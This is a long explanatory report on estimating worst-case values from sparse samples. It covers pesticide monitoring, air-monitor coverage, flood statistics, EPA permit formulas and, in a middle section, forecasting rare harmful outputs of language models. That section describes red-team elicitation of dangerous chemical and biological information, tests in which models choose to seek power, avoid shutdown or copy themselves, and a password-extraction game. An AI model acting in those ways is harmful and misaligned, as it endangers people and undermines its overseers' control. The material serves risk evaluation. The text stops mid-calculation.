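The benchmarks predict harm but do not show that any occurred. Streams with more days above a lower toxicity threshold had fewer kinds of mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies, which is some evidence of harm, but other differences between the streams could also explain this. Norman and colleagues found that the weekly composites underestimated the peaks but gave a reasonable approximation of the 90th percentile of total herbicide, insecticide and fungicide concentrations. A cheaper programme can therefore measure moderately high concentrations and still miss the highest ones.

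One proposed remedy is to multiply the estimate from a sparse record by a bias factor. An analyst takes rivers with near-daily records, simulates less frequent sampling, and looks for a multiplier that brings the resulting estimate above the true value 95% of the time. EPA announced plans to derive such factors for individual pesticides and use them in drinking-water assessments.

Mosquin, Aldworth and Chen (2018), in *Evaluation of the use of bias factors with water monitoring data*, tested the method on the herbicide atrazine, using near-daily data from 69 site-years (a site-year is one site sampled for one year). They calculated bias factors from 23 site-years and applied them to the other 46, with simulated sampling every 7, 14, 28 or 90 days. On average, the adjusted estimates covered the true value less often than intended, and for some site-years much less often. As a screening test,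 the method rarely passed a site that should have failed, but it failed an extremely large number that should have passed.

The false alarms arise because the analyst cannot tell whether a set of samples caught the peak. Suppose a river's true peak is 40 µg per litre, and an unlucky set of monthly samples finds no more than 5. Protecting against that case requires multiplying the highest sample by 8. If another set of monthly samples happens to include the peak, the analyst will still multiply by 8 and report 320. Mosquin and colleagues also found that the method did worse where bias factors and true values rose together. The sites with the highest peaks then need the largest corrections, and a factor calculated from other sites will be too small for them.

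A more elaborate alternative is to simulate concentrations for the days without samples. USGS's *Model methodology for estimating pesticide concentration extremes based on sparse monitoring data* describes a statistical model that simulates daily concentrations from weekly or less frequent samples and uses those simulated values to estimate the year's highest daily concentration. The estimate depends on how well the model represents the unsampled days.

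### Fine particles in the United States

Air regulators measure fine particles (PM2.5, those no more than 2.5 micrometres across) at a limited number of sites, so they can miss the places where concentrations are highest. In February 2024, EPA lowered its annual PM2.5 limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³. If the three-year average at any regulatory monitor in an area exceeds the limit, EPA classifies the area as in "nonattainment", which makes it a priority for emission reductions. An area whose monitors are all in its cleaner districts can therefore meet the limit even if the air in other districts exceeds it.

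*U.S. Ambient Air Monitoring Network Has Inadequate Coverage under New PM2.5 Standard* (Wang, Marshall and Apte, 2024) estimates how often this happens. Wang and colleagues compared the 988 monitoring sites active from 2017 to 2019 with a map of estimated concentrations in every census tract of the contiguous United States. The map comes from a statistical model that combines monitor readings with satellite and land-use data. For each of 894 urban areas, they checked whether at least three tracts exceeded 9 µg/m³ on the map, and then whether any tract with a monitor did.

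Wang and colleagues found 89 urban areas over the limit. In 39 of them, or 44%, no monitor stood in a tract above the limit, either because the area had no monitors or because they were all in tracts that met the limit. These 39 areas have about 20 million residents, but most of them live in tracts that meet the limit. Only 2.8 million people live in what the study calls missed hot spots, meaning tracts above the limit that the network fails to capture. Another 41 million live in tracts above the limit in areas where a monitor detects the problem. The network therefore misses 44% of the areas over the limit but only about 6% of the people in tracts over the limit. Of the people it misses, 39% live in low-income tracts, compared with 28% of the whole population.

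Because one high reading is enough to put a whole area in nonattainment, a few well-placed monitors can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of adding one monitor to each of the ten urban areas with the most people in missed hot spots. They found that the number of people in missed hot spots would fall from 2.8 million to 0.9 million.

These hot spots, however, are model estimates, not measurements. The model's typical error on readings held back for testing was 14% to 16%, or about 1.4 µg/m³ at these concentrations. The missed hot spots average 9.2 µg/m³, only 0.2 above the limit. Averaging over three years reduces the error, but only to about 0.8 µg/m³ even if the errors in different years are independent. The map is therefore not accurate enough to show that any particular tract near the limit exceeds it.

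The national total is more reliable than the classification of any one tract, because some of the errors cancel. Wang and colleagues report that the model slightly underestimates concentrations, which makes their count conservative. They also found similar gaps when they analyzed each year separately, used a different satellite-based map, and applied other definitions of nonattainment. A harder problem is that the readings held back to check the model also came from monitors. If monitors tend to be located away from the worst sources, those readings don't test the model in the places in dispute.

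The result also depends on the limit. Wang and colleagues found no missed urban areas with a limit of 11 µg/m³, but with the World Health Organization's guideline of 5, the network would miss about 60% of the areas over the limit. On this map, the network detects the most polluted cities and misses places just above the new limit. A small, intense hot spot might not appear on the map at all, since models of this kind tend to smooth out local peaks.

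### Variation within a neighbourhood

Denser measurements can show how much a coarse map leaves out. *Spatially dense air pollutant sampling* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports mobile measurements from eight Pittsburgh neighbourhoods, each about one square kilometre, taken on up to 25 days. Nitrogen dioxide reached five times the regional background in places. Ultrafine particles, the smallest measured, differed within a single neighbourhood by up to 2.4 times the background. But the mass of particles smaller than one micrometre, which are part of PM2.5, varied by less than 1 µg/m³ within most neighbourhoods.

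A single monitor can represent a neighbourhood fairly well for fine particles but badly for nitrogen dioxide. Li and colleagues concluded that mapping these pollutants accurately in many urban areas would take more than one or two monitors per square kilometre. The US regulatory network has about one fine-particle site for every 250,000 people. The average missed hot spot exceeds the fine-particle limit by only about 0.2 µg/m³, so even a difference of 1 µg/m³ between two streets can matter to a regulator.

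Bhardwaj, Balashankar and colleagues added 28 low-cost sensors to Delhi's 32 public ones and ran them from May 2018 to November 2020 (*Comprehensive Monitoring of Air Pollution Hotspots Using Sparse Sensor Networks*, 2024). They counted a location as a hot spot for a month if, for example, its monthly average exceeded 90 µg/m³. The public network recorded 660 of these monthly hot spots, and the added sensors recorded 189 more, which the researchers call hidden hot spots.

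The 189 hidden hot spots are weaker evidence of a gap in the public network than the total suggests. Any hot spot at an added sensor counted as hidden because no public monitor stood at the same spot. In most winter months every public location was also a hot spot, so a new sensor almost anywhere in the city would probably have found some. The public monitors averaged about 21 hot-spot months each and the added sensors about 7, although some sensors may have run for only part of the period. The added sensors showed that several neighbourhoods without a public monitor had high pollution for ten months or more, but not that the public network had missed the worst places.

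### What a network built for averages can support

Defenders of the US network say it was not meant to find every hot spot. Sherri Hunt, an atmospheric chemist at EPA, told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that the agency designed it to measure overall pollution across the country. She added that the network reflected the previous limit and that EPA expected to change the network for the new one. Wang and colleagues agree that federal rules direct the monitors mainly at area-wide air quality.

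A network built for that purpose can show whether pollution is rising or falling, provided its monitors stay in one place and use the same method. At LaPlace, for example, such monitors showed that average chloroprene fell after the 2018 controls. The network can also establish a regional background level and, for pollutants that vary little over a few streets, give a fair estimate of what most people nearby breathe. A reading above the limit is also good evidence that the limit has been exceeded, wherever the monitor stands.

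Readings below the limit at every monitor do not show that the whole area is below the limit. Wang and colleagues estimate that 23% of the US population lives in a tract with higher concentrations than the most polluted monitored tract in the same urban area. These gaps exist because the network was built to measure averages, so its readings cannot justify the nonattainment rule's treatment of an area as clean when no monitor exceeds the limit.

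Cheap or mobile sensors could fill some of the gaps. Hunt thought EPA was unlikely to add them to the regulatory network, because the network's data have to meet strict federal standards. Those standards are a sound reason not to declare an area in nonattainment based on a cheap sensor's reading, but such a reading can still be accurate enough to help an agency decide where to put its next regulatory monitor.

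### Spreading samples or aiming them

An agency with money for more samples can spread them evenly or take them where it expects the highest concentrations. The better choice depends on the claim it wants to make.

Suppose an agency can sample ten of a region's 100 districts and wants to find the worst one, meaning the one with the highest concentration. It ranks the districts using a dispersion model, which calculates where the wind carries emissions. The agency thinks there is a 60% chance that the model's top ten include the worst district, compared with a 10% chance for ten districts chosen at random. Sampling the model's top ten is better for this purpose than sampling at random, as long as the model does better than chance.

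The readings from the top ten don't represent the whole region, though, just as a model's answers to deliberately difficult prompts don't represent its answers to ordinary ones. To estimate the regional average or how common high values are, the agency needs samples spread across the region.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Detecting Hot Spots*, a guide to its sampling software, recommends first sampling the places where contamination is most likely. If the investigator finds nothing there, the next step is to lay a regular grid over the site from a random starting point. The grid formula requires treating the remaining locations as equally likely to be contaminated, which is more reasonable once the most obvious places have tested clean.

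Targeted sampling can also improve an estimate of the average if the analyst knows how to weight the samples. Farmers apply most herbicides in a short season, so winter samples usually contain very little. *Effects of sampling strategies on estimates of annual mean herbicide concentrations* used simulations of midwestern rivers to compare sampling plans. Sampling more often in spring and early summer, and assuming a concentration of zero in late summer and winter, gave more accurate annual means than sampling once a quarter. This improvement depends on knowing when farmers spray, so if they began to spray in autumn, the assumed zeros would hide the added herbicide.

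The atrazine programme that supplied the data for the bias-factor test targets the 20% of watersheds that a USGS model ranks as most vulnerable to runoff (Stone, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Atrazine Ecological Monitoring Program*). Its data should therefore not be used to describe a typical American stream, but they can support a worst-case argument: if concentrations are acceptable in the most vulnerable watersheds, they are probably acceptable elsewhere. The strength of this argument depends on how accurately the model ranks vulnerability.

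When an agency chooses where to sample, it can miss pollution from sources it didn't take into account. At LaPlace, a dispersion model based on the plant's stacks would have put monitors where the stack emissions came down, without accounting for the fumes that allegedly escaped from dumped waste. An agency can check its model by taking some samples at randomly chosen places. A few random samples are more likely to reveal that the model is wrong across much of the region than to find the one place it left out. If the agency samples ten of 100 districts at random, it has only a 10% chance of including any particular district.

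## Extrapolating from the largest values observed

The spacing between the largest values observed can sometimes be used to estimate values larger than any yet seen. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that explains when this works. A river authority with 40 years of flow records might use it to estimate how high the river will rise once in a century, and a developer who has tested a model on a thousand queries might use it to estimate how bad the worst response in a hundred thousand will be.

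### Why the largest values follow a pattern

The average of many independent measurements tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of what someone is measuring. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest of them.

Take a quantity whose chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), which statisticians call an exponential tail. The largest of n independent measurements is below x only if all n of them are, and the probability of that is (1 − e^(−x))^n. The maximum grows roughly as ln n, so it helps to write x as ln n + z. The probability then becomes

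(1 − e^(−z)/n)^n ≈ e^(−e^(−z))

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the distribution of the maximum keeps the same shape, known as the Gumbel distribution, as the number of measurements n grows. Taking ten times as many measurements raises the maximum by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on average.

Many other quantities, including normally distributed ones, lead to the same limit. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maximum converges to a fixed distribution, that distribution has one of three forms. The Gumbel form applies to tails that thin out about as fast as an exponential or faster. The Fréchet form applies to heavy tails, in which very large values are much more common. The reverse Weibull form applies to many quantities with an upper bound.

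An analyst who uses only the maximum of each year throws away the second-largest value, even if it was larger than most years' maxima. The alternative is to keep every measurement above a high threshold. For the same broad class of quantities, the amount y by which a measurement exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

chance that the excess is greater than y ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

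Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, no value can be more than σ/|ξ| above the threshold. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit.

The shape parameter has little effect near the threshold but a very large effect far above it. Suppose an air monitor has a threshold of 20 µg/m³ and a scale of 10 µg/m³.

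| Level exceeded by this share of the readings above 20 | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 38 | 43 | 49 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 66 | 96 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57 | 89 | 169 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 65 | 135 | 470 |

An analyst with 30 readings above the threshold can check the first row but not the others. With so few readings, the standard error of an estimate of ξ is about 0.18 when the true value is zero, so all three columns are compatible with the data. The theory narrows the possible tails to one family of curves, but an analyst often cannot tell from a small sample which curve is right.

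### The 100-year flood

The T-year return level is the value that has a 1/T chance of being exceeded in any one year. The best-known example is the 100-year flood, which the US government adopted in the 1960s as the basis for its flood insurance programme. The name misleads many people, because two such floods can happen in successive years. According to the US Geological Survey handout *100-Year Flood* (2010), a house on land that the 100-year flood would reach has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99^30).

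Hydrologists have to extrapolate because, by the same calculation, a 30-year record has a 74% chance of containing no flood as large as the 100-year flood. They fit a curve to each year's highest flow and use it to estimate the flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a given year. According to USGS's *Floods recurrence intervals and 100 year floods*, this requires at least ten years of data, and hydrologists typically have more confidence in an analysis based on 30 or more. US agencies usually fit the log-Pearson type III distribution, which is not one of the three limiting forms, but they have the same difficulty choosing a curve for floods larger than most of those on record.

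For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the estimated 100-year flood is 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400, or from 17% below the estimate to 27% above it. The corresponding water levels, which matter more to someone building a house or a levee, range from 20.6 to 22.85 feet.

A confidence interval of this kind accounts for chance in which floods occurred during the record, but normally not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that the river has changed. USGS describes an estimate from the first 20 years of data for the Cedar River at Cedar Rapids, Iowa (1903 to 1922) as "quite different" from one that uses the whole record to 2008.

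A longer record reduces the first kind of error but can make the last kind worse. Flood-control dams lowered the 100-year flood on the Green River in Washington State, and urban development raised it on Boneyard Creek in Illinois. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that long-term changes in rainfall can also alter the 100-year flood. If a warmer climate doubles the annual chance of a given flood from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one in 30 years rises from 26% to 45%. But the expected number in 30 years rises only from 0.3 to 0.6, so detecting the change by counting floods would take far too long.

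Hydrologists can also look for evidence from before the gauge existed. The revised US guidelines use a method that includes historical accounts and paleofloods, which are floods that left physical traces such as sediment (England and Farmer, 2018, *Confidence Intervals for Bulletin 17C Flood Frequency*). This evidence can show that a river can produce a flood far larger than any the gauge has measured. But the older the evidence is, the less likely the climate and the catchment were the same as they are now.

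### The same method for language models

A tester who sends a query once and gets a safe answer does not learn how close the model came to giving a harmful one. The chance of a harmful answer to that query may be one in ten or one in ten million. Jones and colleagues use this chance, the query's elicitation probability p, in the way that a hydrologist uses the height of ordinary floods. Their method has five steps:

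1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest has a share of about 1/m of the queries at or above it, the second-highest 2/m, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is that share.
5. For n queries in use, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

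Suppose that 1 in 100 of a model's queries has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.001. For simplicity, the line here goes through these two points instead of ten. The score rises by 0.29 between them, and along the line it rises by another 0.29 with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Top share of queries | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
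|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 0.02 |

On this forecast, the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the harmful answer about one time in 50. Because of the unusual score, p approaches 1 along the line but never reaches it. Extrapolating the tenfold rise in p from the first row to the second would instead give 0.1 for the top 1 in 100,000 and an impossible probability of 10 for the top 1 in ten million.

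The worst query is only a small part of the risk. If people send each of the 100,000 queries once, the worst one contributes 0.02 expected harmful answers. The values on the line for the worst 1,000 queries add up to about 0.5 expected harmful answers, which implies roughly a 40% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the chance of at least one failure during use could be high even when no single query was likely to cause one.

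Small errors in the measured values can also greatly change the forecast. If the top 1 in 1,000 had a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would be 0.06. If it had a probability of 0.0005, the forecast would be 0.006, a tenth as large. Using ten scores instead of two reduces this problem, but the highest few still strongly influence the slope.

A straight line corresponds to an exponential tail for the scores, with a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect a straight line. The first is that extreme value theory makes the Gumbel form common, though this leaves the other two forms possible. The second is an analogy between drawing more queries to find the worst one and training a model for longer, which is known to improve its performance along a similar curve. Even the Gumbel form does not guarantee a line that is straight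 enough. The normal distribution leads to Gumbel maxima, but *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, by Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum, lists it among the tails that the line does not fit, because the logarithm of its tail probability keeps curving downwards. The best argument for the method is therefore its forecasting record.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries, and they measured how four models responded: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They then split the queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each evaluation set to forecast the highest p in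 the deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual value.

They compared this method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
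|---|---|---|
| Average error, highest p in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of queries with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline did worse because most of its data came from ordinary queries, which give little information about the worst ones. It also underestimated risk more often, which is the more dangerous error.

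The line's forecasts of the highest p were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by about three and a half orders of magnitude or more on average. Many of these errors may have had no practical importance, because some of the true probabilities were far below one in a trillion, and a forecast of 10⁻²⁵ instead of 10⁻³⁰ would not change a decision. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

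The average forecast error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude 86% of the time. Jones and colleagues give this figure in their public summary, but it describes one of the more favourable settings.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular sentence containing the harmful information. A tester can calculate this from the model's word probabilities in a single pass, without generating any answers. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. Where the highest p rose from below 0.5 in evaluation to above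 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

That version of the method needs many more answers because it measures p precisely for each query. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 answers, enough to try 100,000 different queries once. Reweighting methods may reduce the number of answers needed to measure each p.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The line's advantage was smaller on questions where that probability had stayed below 0.5 in evaluation,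 with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the baseline, and these are the questions a developer would most need to forecast. Choosing an action in a multiple-choice question is also different from taking it.

The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and the tests from 1,000 queries to 90,000 covered about two. If the tail bends or a new kind of failure appears in the other four, these tests would not have shown it. The method also does not yet provide an uncertainty interval like the one for the Big Piney River. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, so the study does not cover changes in what users ask.

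### Why forecasts are usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out the sources of the method's errors mathematically. The first is the small number of scores. Even if the tail is perfectly straight and the tester makes no mistakes, a line through the top ten scores gives a forecast that is too high on average. This is partly because the highest score in a sample tends to lie above the value its rank implies, which tilts the line upwards.

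One unit of error is the rise in score that comes with about 2.7 times as many queries (the exact factor is e, the base of natural logarithms). A forecast that is one unit too high is therefore the same as forecasting for a deployment 2.7 times too large.

| Deployment size relative to the evaluation | Average overestimate (units) | Equivalent error in deployment size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.79 | 2.2 times too large |
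| 100 times | 1.53 | 4.6 times too large |
| 1,000 times | 2.26 | 9.6 times too large |

In the worked example, which extrapolates from 1,000 queries to 100,000, an overestimate of 1.53 units would roughly double the forecast probability. The errors in a million simulated trials on an exponential tail matched the theory almost exactly. The bias is also consistent with the finding by Jones and colleagues that only 34% of their forecasts were too low, since an unbiased method would be too low about half the time.

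For a safety test, an overestimate is usually better than an underestimate, but it may lead a developer to delay a safe model or spend money on a problem that does not exist. The forecasts are too high only on average, so any particular forecast may still be too low.

The second source of error is curvature. If high scores become steadily harder to reach, the true tail falls below the line and the forecast is again too high. If the tail is heavier than an exponential, the true values rise above the line, which offsets some or all of the usual overestimate. Using more than ten scores reduces the effect of chance on the line, but the added scores come from further down the distribution, where the slope may differ.

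### Failures that the test set does not contain

A rare failure mode can reverse the usual bias. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses an unusual attack that works on half its attempts, and that the model handles everything else as in the worked example. A test set of 1,000 queries has a chance of

(1 − 10⁻⁴)^1,000 ≈ 90%

of containing no example of the attack. Over 30,000 queries in use, the chance of at least one example is

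1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^30,000 ≈ 95%

If the two sets are independent, there is about an 86% chance that the attack is missing from the test but present in use. In that case, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them forecasts a highest p of about 0.01 for the 30,000 queries, while the true value is 0.5. On average, the attack appears three times in 30,000 queries, and it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

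Better curve fitting cannot solve this problem, because the ten scores contain no information about the attack. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto curve, which can represent heavier tails, would miss it too. By the rule of three, a test set needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including an attack this rare. Extrapolation can forecast how bad the worst examples of a known failure mode will be, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to discover another one.

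Even then, one example is not enough to describe the attack's tail. If one or two of the top ten scores come from the attack and the rest from ordinary queries, the line depends heavily on the exact number of attack scores, and forecasts from different test sets will vary widely. The method works again once nearly all of the top ten come from the attack. In this example, that would take well over 100,000 test queries.

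Hydrologists have a similar problem. According to USGS, floods can result from long rain over a wide area, a violent local thunderstorm or melting snow. Thirty years of snowmelt floods would be a poor guide to the flood that a rare summer storm could cause on the same river.

### The tails of real conversations

The attack in that example is invented, but Schwarzer and Niekum examined tails in real data from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They used up to 602,365 English-language conversations and several scores, some calculated with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They then made forecasts from samples of 5,000 for samples of 50,000. For these forecasts, the usual bias alone would give an average error of +0.79 units.

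| Score | Average forecast error (units) |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, as rated by a classifier | +2.46 |
| Length of the reply | +1.85 |
| How improbable the model found the reply, per token | +0.83 |
| Probability that the reply starts with a harmful word | +0.35 |
| How improbable the model found the reply, in total | −0.66 |

Four of the five forecasts were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum think the largest errors arose mainly because the scores have an upper limit, such as the maximum length of a reply, and the extrapolated line continues past it. They drew samples in two ways, and the second roughly halved the error for reply length, so the direction of these errors is better established than their size.

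Most of the scores that Schwarzer and Niekum used do not directly measure failures. A long reply is harmless, and a toxicity rating does not measure whether someone could use an answer to make a weapon. The analysis is good evidence that no single correction will suit every score, but it does not show that forecasts of dangerous behaviour are generally too high, and it cannot rule out rare failure modes in ordinary conversations.

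### Training a model to have predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits. During additional training, they repeatedly split a pool of test queries at random into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, forecast from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error on the second.

This objective has a weakness, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. In early attempts, training often made failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a query, and added a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour.

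One test of the method used Qwen3-0.6B in a game where the model holds a secret password and must not reveal it. Each password came with 1,870 prompts, including six strings that a program had optimised to extract it. The evaluation sets had only 44 prompts and usually contained none of the six, while the deployment sets had 891 and contained about three on average. On passwords not seen in training, the method reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the password, or correcting the original forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than 20. The method also made the model's chance of revealing the password to the worst prompt negligible.

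In a second experiment, a program had to cross a small grid, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps. The new method improved forecasts by a factor of 14, about the same as direct training to avoid bad outcomes, which improved them by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further correction to both sets of forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for direct training.

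The improvement was much smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where the squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4 and results varied considerably across three runs. The larger model's forecasts were more accurate before training, which left less to gain, but its error after training was also much higher than the smaller model's. Schwarzer and Niekum had too little computing time to compare the method with direct training at that size.

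The method is best treated as a proof of concept, mainly because the training pool contained the rare failure mode. The final test used new passwords but the same type of attack. A developer who has examples of an attack can train against it, and these results suggest that doing so can also improve the forecast. They do not show that the training would help with an attack the developer has never seen, which is when the original forecast fails.

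### Checks to make before relying on a forecast

A developer can test an extrapolation on existing data. With 10,000 measured queries, the developer can draw 100 at random, forecast the highest p among the rest, compare the forecast with the true value, and repeat this many times. The spread of the errors gives a rough uncertainty interval for a forecast that extends by the same factor of 100, from 10,000 queries to a million. This assumes that the tail keeps the same shape over the next two orders of magnitude. If the forecasts on existing data are poor, the developer has no reason to expect better ones for a million queries.

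The line should also stay about the same when the analyst fits it differently. Plotting the scores against the logarithm of their rank shows whether the largest scores fall on a straight line. Refitting with the top 20 or 50 scores shows whether the forecast depends on using only the top ten. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution gives a range for the shape parameter. If that range includes clearly positive values, the developer should report the higher forecast that a heavy tail would give.

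The measurements of p need checking too. If a tester samples 100 answers per query, a query with a true p of one in 10,000 will nearly always show no harmful answers, and an estimate of zero has a score of minus infinity. Jones and colleagues increased the number of answers to 500 when fewer than ten queries for a substance had produced a harmful one. Testers should also check by hand how the keyword or judge classified answers to the top ten queries, because a few false alarms there can determine the whole line.

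To look for separate failure modes, the analyst can read the top ten queries and see whether they have something in common. If they include several kinds of attack or several languages, each needs its own tail estimate, with enough queries to support it. The analyst should also report, alongside the forecast, how large a failure mode the test set could have missed. A set of 1,000 representative queries could miss any mode that makes up less than about 0.3% of use.

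These checks matter most when the forecast risk is low. If a line through the top ten scores indicates that some query in the first million will probably produce instructions for a nerve agent, a developer has good reason to delay release even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. A forecast that no query will do so is reliable only if the test set also covers every important failure mode, and the developer needs separate evidence that it does.

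## Regulatory models that project a maximum from few measurements

Fitting a line to the ten highest results requires at least ten useful results, and regulators often have fewer. A factory may submit four samples of its wastewater with a permit application, and a power station may have no air monitor near it. The regulator then has to use outside knowledge, either about how much that kind of pollutant usually varies or about the physics of how it spreads from the source.

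### The "reasonable potential" of a discharge

A factory or sewage works that discharges into a US river needs a permit. The permit must limit a pollutant if the discharge has "reasonable potential" to push the river above a water quality standard. A 1991 EPA technical support document explains how to decide this from a few samples. States have their own instructions for the same analysis, such as Oregon's directive to its permit staff.

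EPA's method assumes that concentrations in the discharge follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. EPA found that this distribution fit its discharge records well. The method measures spread by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When there are fewer than ten samples, EPA considers any estimate of the spread too uncertain and generally uses a coefficient of 0.6.

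The first step is to work out how high in the distribution the largest sample is likely to be. All n samples fall below the level that a share p of the discharge stays under with probability p^n. Setting this probability to 1% gives

p = 0.01^(1/n)

With a single sample, the regulator can be 99% confident only that it is above the 1st percentile. The largest of ten samples is above the 63rd percentile with the same confidence.

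The second step is to calculate how far that percentile is from the 99th, which serves as the projected maximum. For a coefficient of variation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the logarithms is √ln(1 + 0.6²), or 0.55. On a bell curve, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the middle and the 99th is 2.33 above it, so the multiplier for a single sample is

e^(0.55 × (2.33 + 2.33)) ≈ 13

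The 63rd percentile is 0.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the multiplier for the largest of ten samples is

e^(0.55 × (2.33 − 0.33)) ≈ 3

In EPA's worked example, four samples of a discharge measure 5, 2, 9 and 6 toxic units. Nine toxic units means that the waste water has to be diluted about ninefold before test organisms show no long-term effect. The river dilutes the discharge until it makes up 2% of the water, and the multiplier for four samples is 4.7. The projected maximum in the river is

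9 × 4.7 × 0.02 = 0.85

The standard is 1.0, so the factory does not need a limit. With a coefficient of variation of 0.7 instead of 0.6, EPA's table gives a multiplier of 5.9 and the projection rises to 1.06, so the factory would need a limit. A regulator may also choose 95% confidence and the 95th percentile, which lowers the multiplier to 2.6 and the projection to 0.47.

Having fewer samples usually counts against the factory. If it had submitted only the sample that measured 9, the projection would have been 2.4. The sample that measured 5 would have given 1.3 on its own, and the one that measured 2 would have given 0.53, so a factory can still pass with one lucky sample. If the log-normal assumption is right, half of all projections from a single sample are more than 3.6 times the true 99th percentile, and half of those from ten samples are more than 1.9 times it. A factory whose discharge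 is close to the standard therefore has a good reason to pay for more tests.

The assumed flow of the river can matter more than the multiplier. According to EPA, most permit holders' discharges are diluted between 100 and 1,000 times at average flow, but only 1 to 10 times at low flow. The agency recommends using low flow and assuming that the discharge's toxicity to the most sensitive species peaks at the same time.

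This is a worst-case projection, so it does not estimate how often the river will exceed the standard. The discharge is above its 99th percentile on 1% of days. If the river is at low flow on 1% of days and the two conditions are unrelated, they coincide about once in 27 years. They may well be related, for example if a factory uses less water in a drought and its waste becomes more concentrated.

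The multiplier also cannot correct for samples that all come from one season. EPA notes that a sewage plant's discharge may be toxic to invertebrates in summer because of pesticides and to fish in winter because of ammonia. It therefore recommends testing three species every quarter for at least a year.

### The upper prediction limit for air pollutants

Emission standards for toxic air pollutants use a similar calculation for a different purpose. US law requires the limit for existing plants to be at least as strict as the average level achieved by the best-performing 12% of them. For new plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the level achieved by the best-controlled similar plant.

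EPA's data usually come from tests consisting of three samples of a plant's chimney gas. The D.C. Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court that reviews these standards, described the three samples as "snapshots" that do not show what a plant emits at all times and under all conditions. If EPA set the limit at the average of the measured results, a typical plant in the best-performing group would fail about half of its future tests. The agency therefore adds a margin for variation and sets the limit at what it calls the upper prediction limit.

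Sentelle (2013), in *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, an opinion for the same court, explains the terms of the formula:

limit = x̄ + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here x̄ is the mean of n past test runs, s is their standard deviation, and m is the number of runs a plant will average in a future test. The factor t comes from a statistical table for 99% confidence, and it is larger when n is small because s is less reliable. If the data are representative and follow a bell curve, the average of the next m runs has a 99% chance of falling below the limit.

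Suppose the past runs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a future test averages three runs. With only three past runs, t is 6.96, and the limit is

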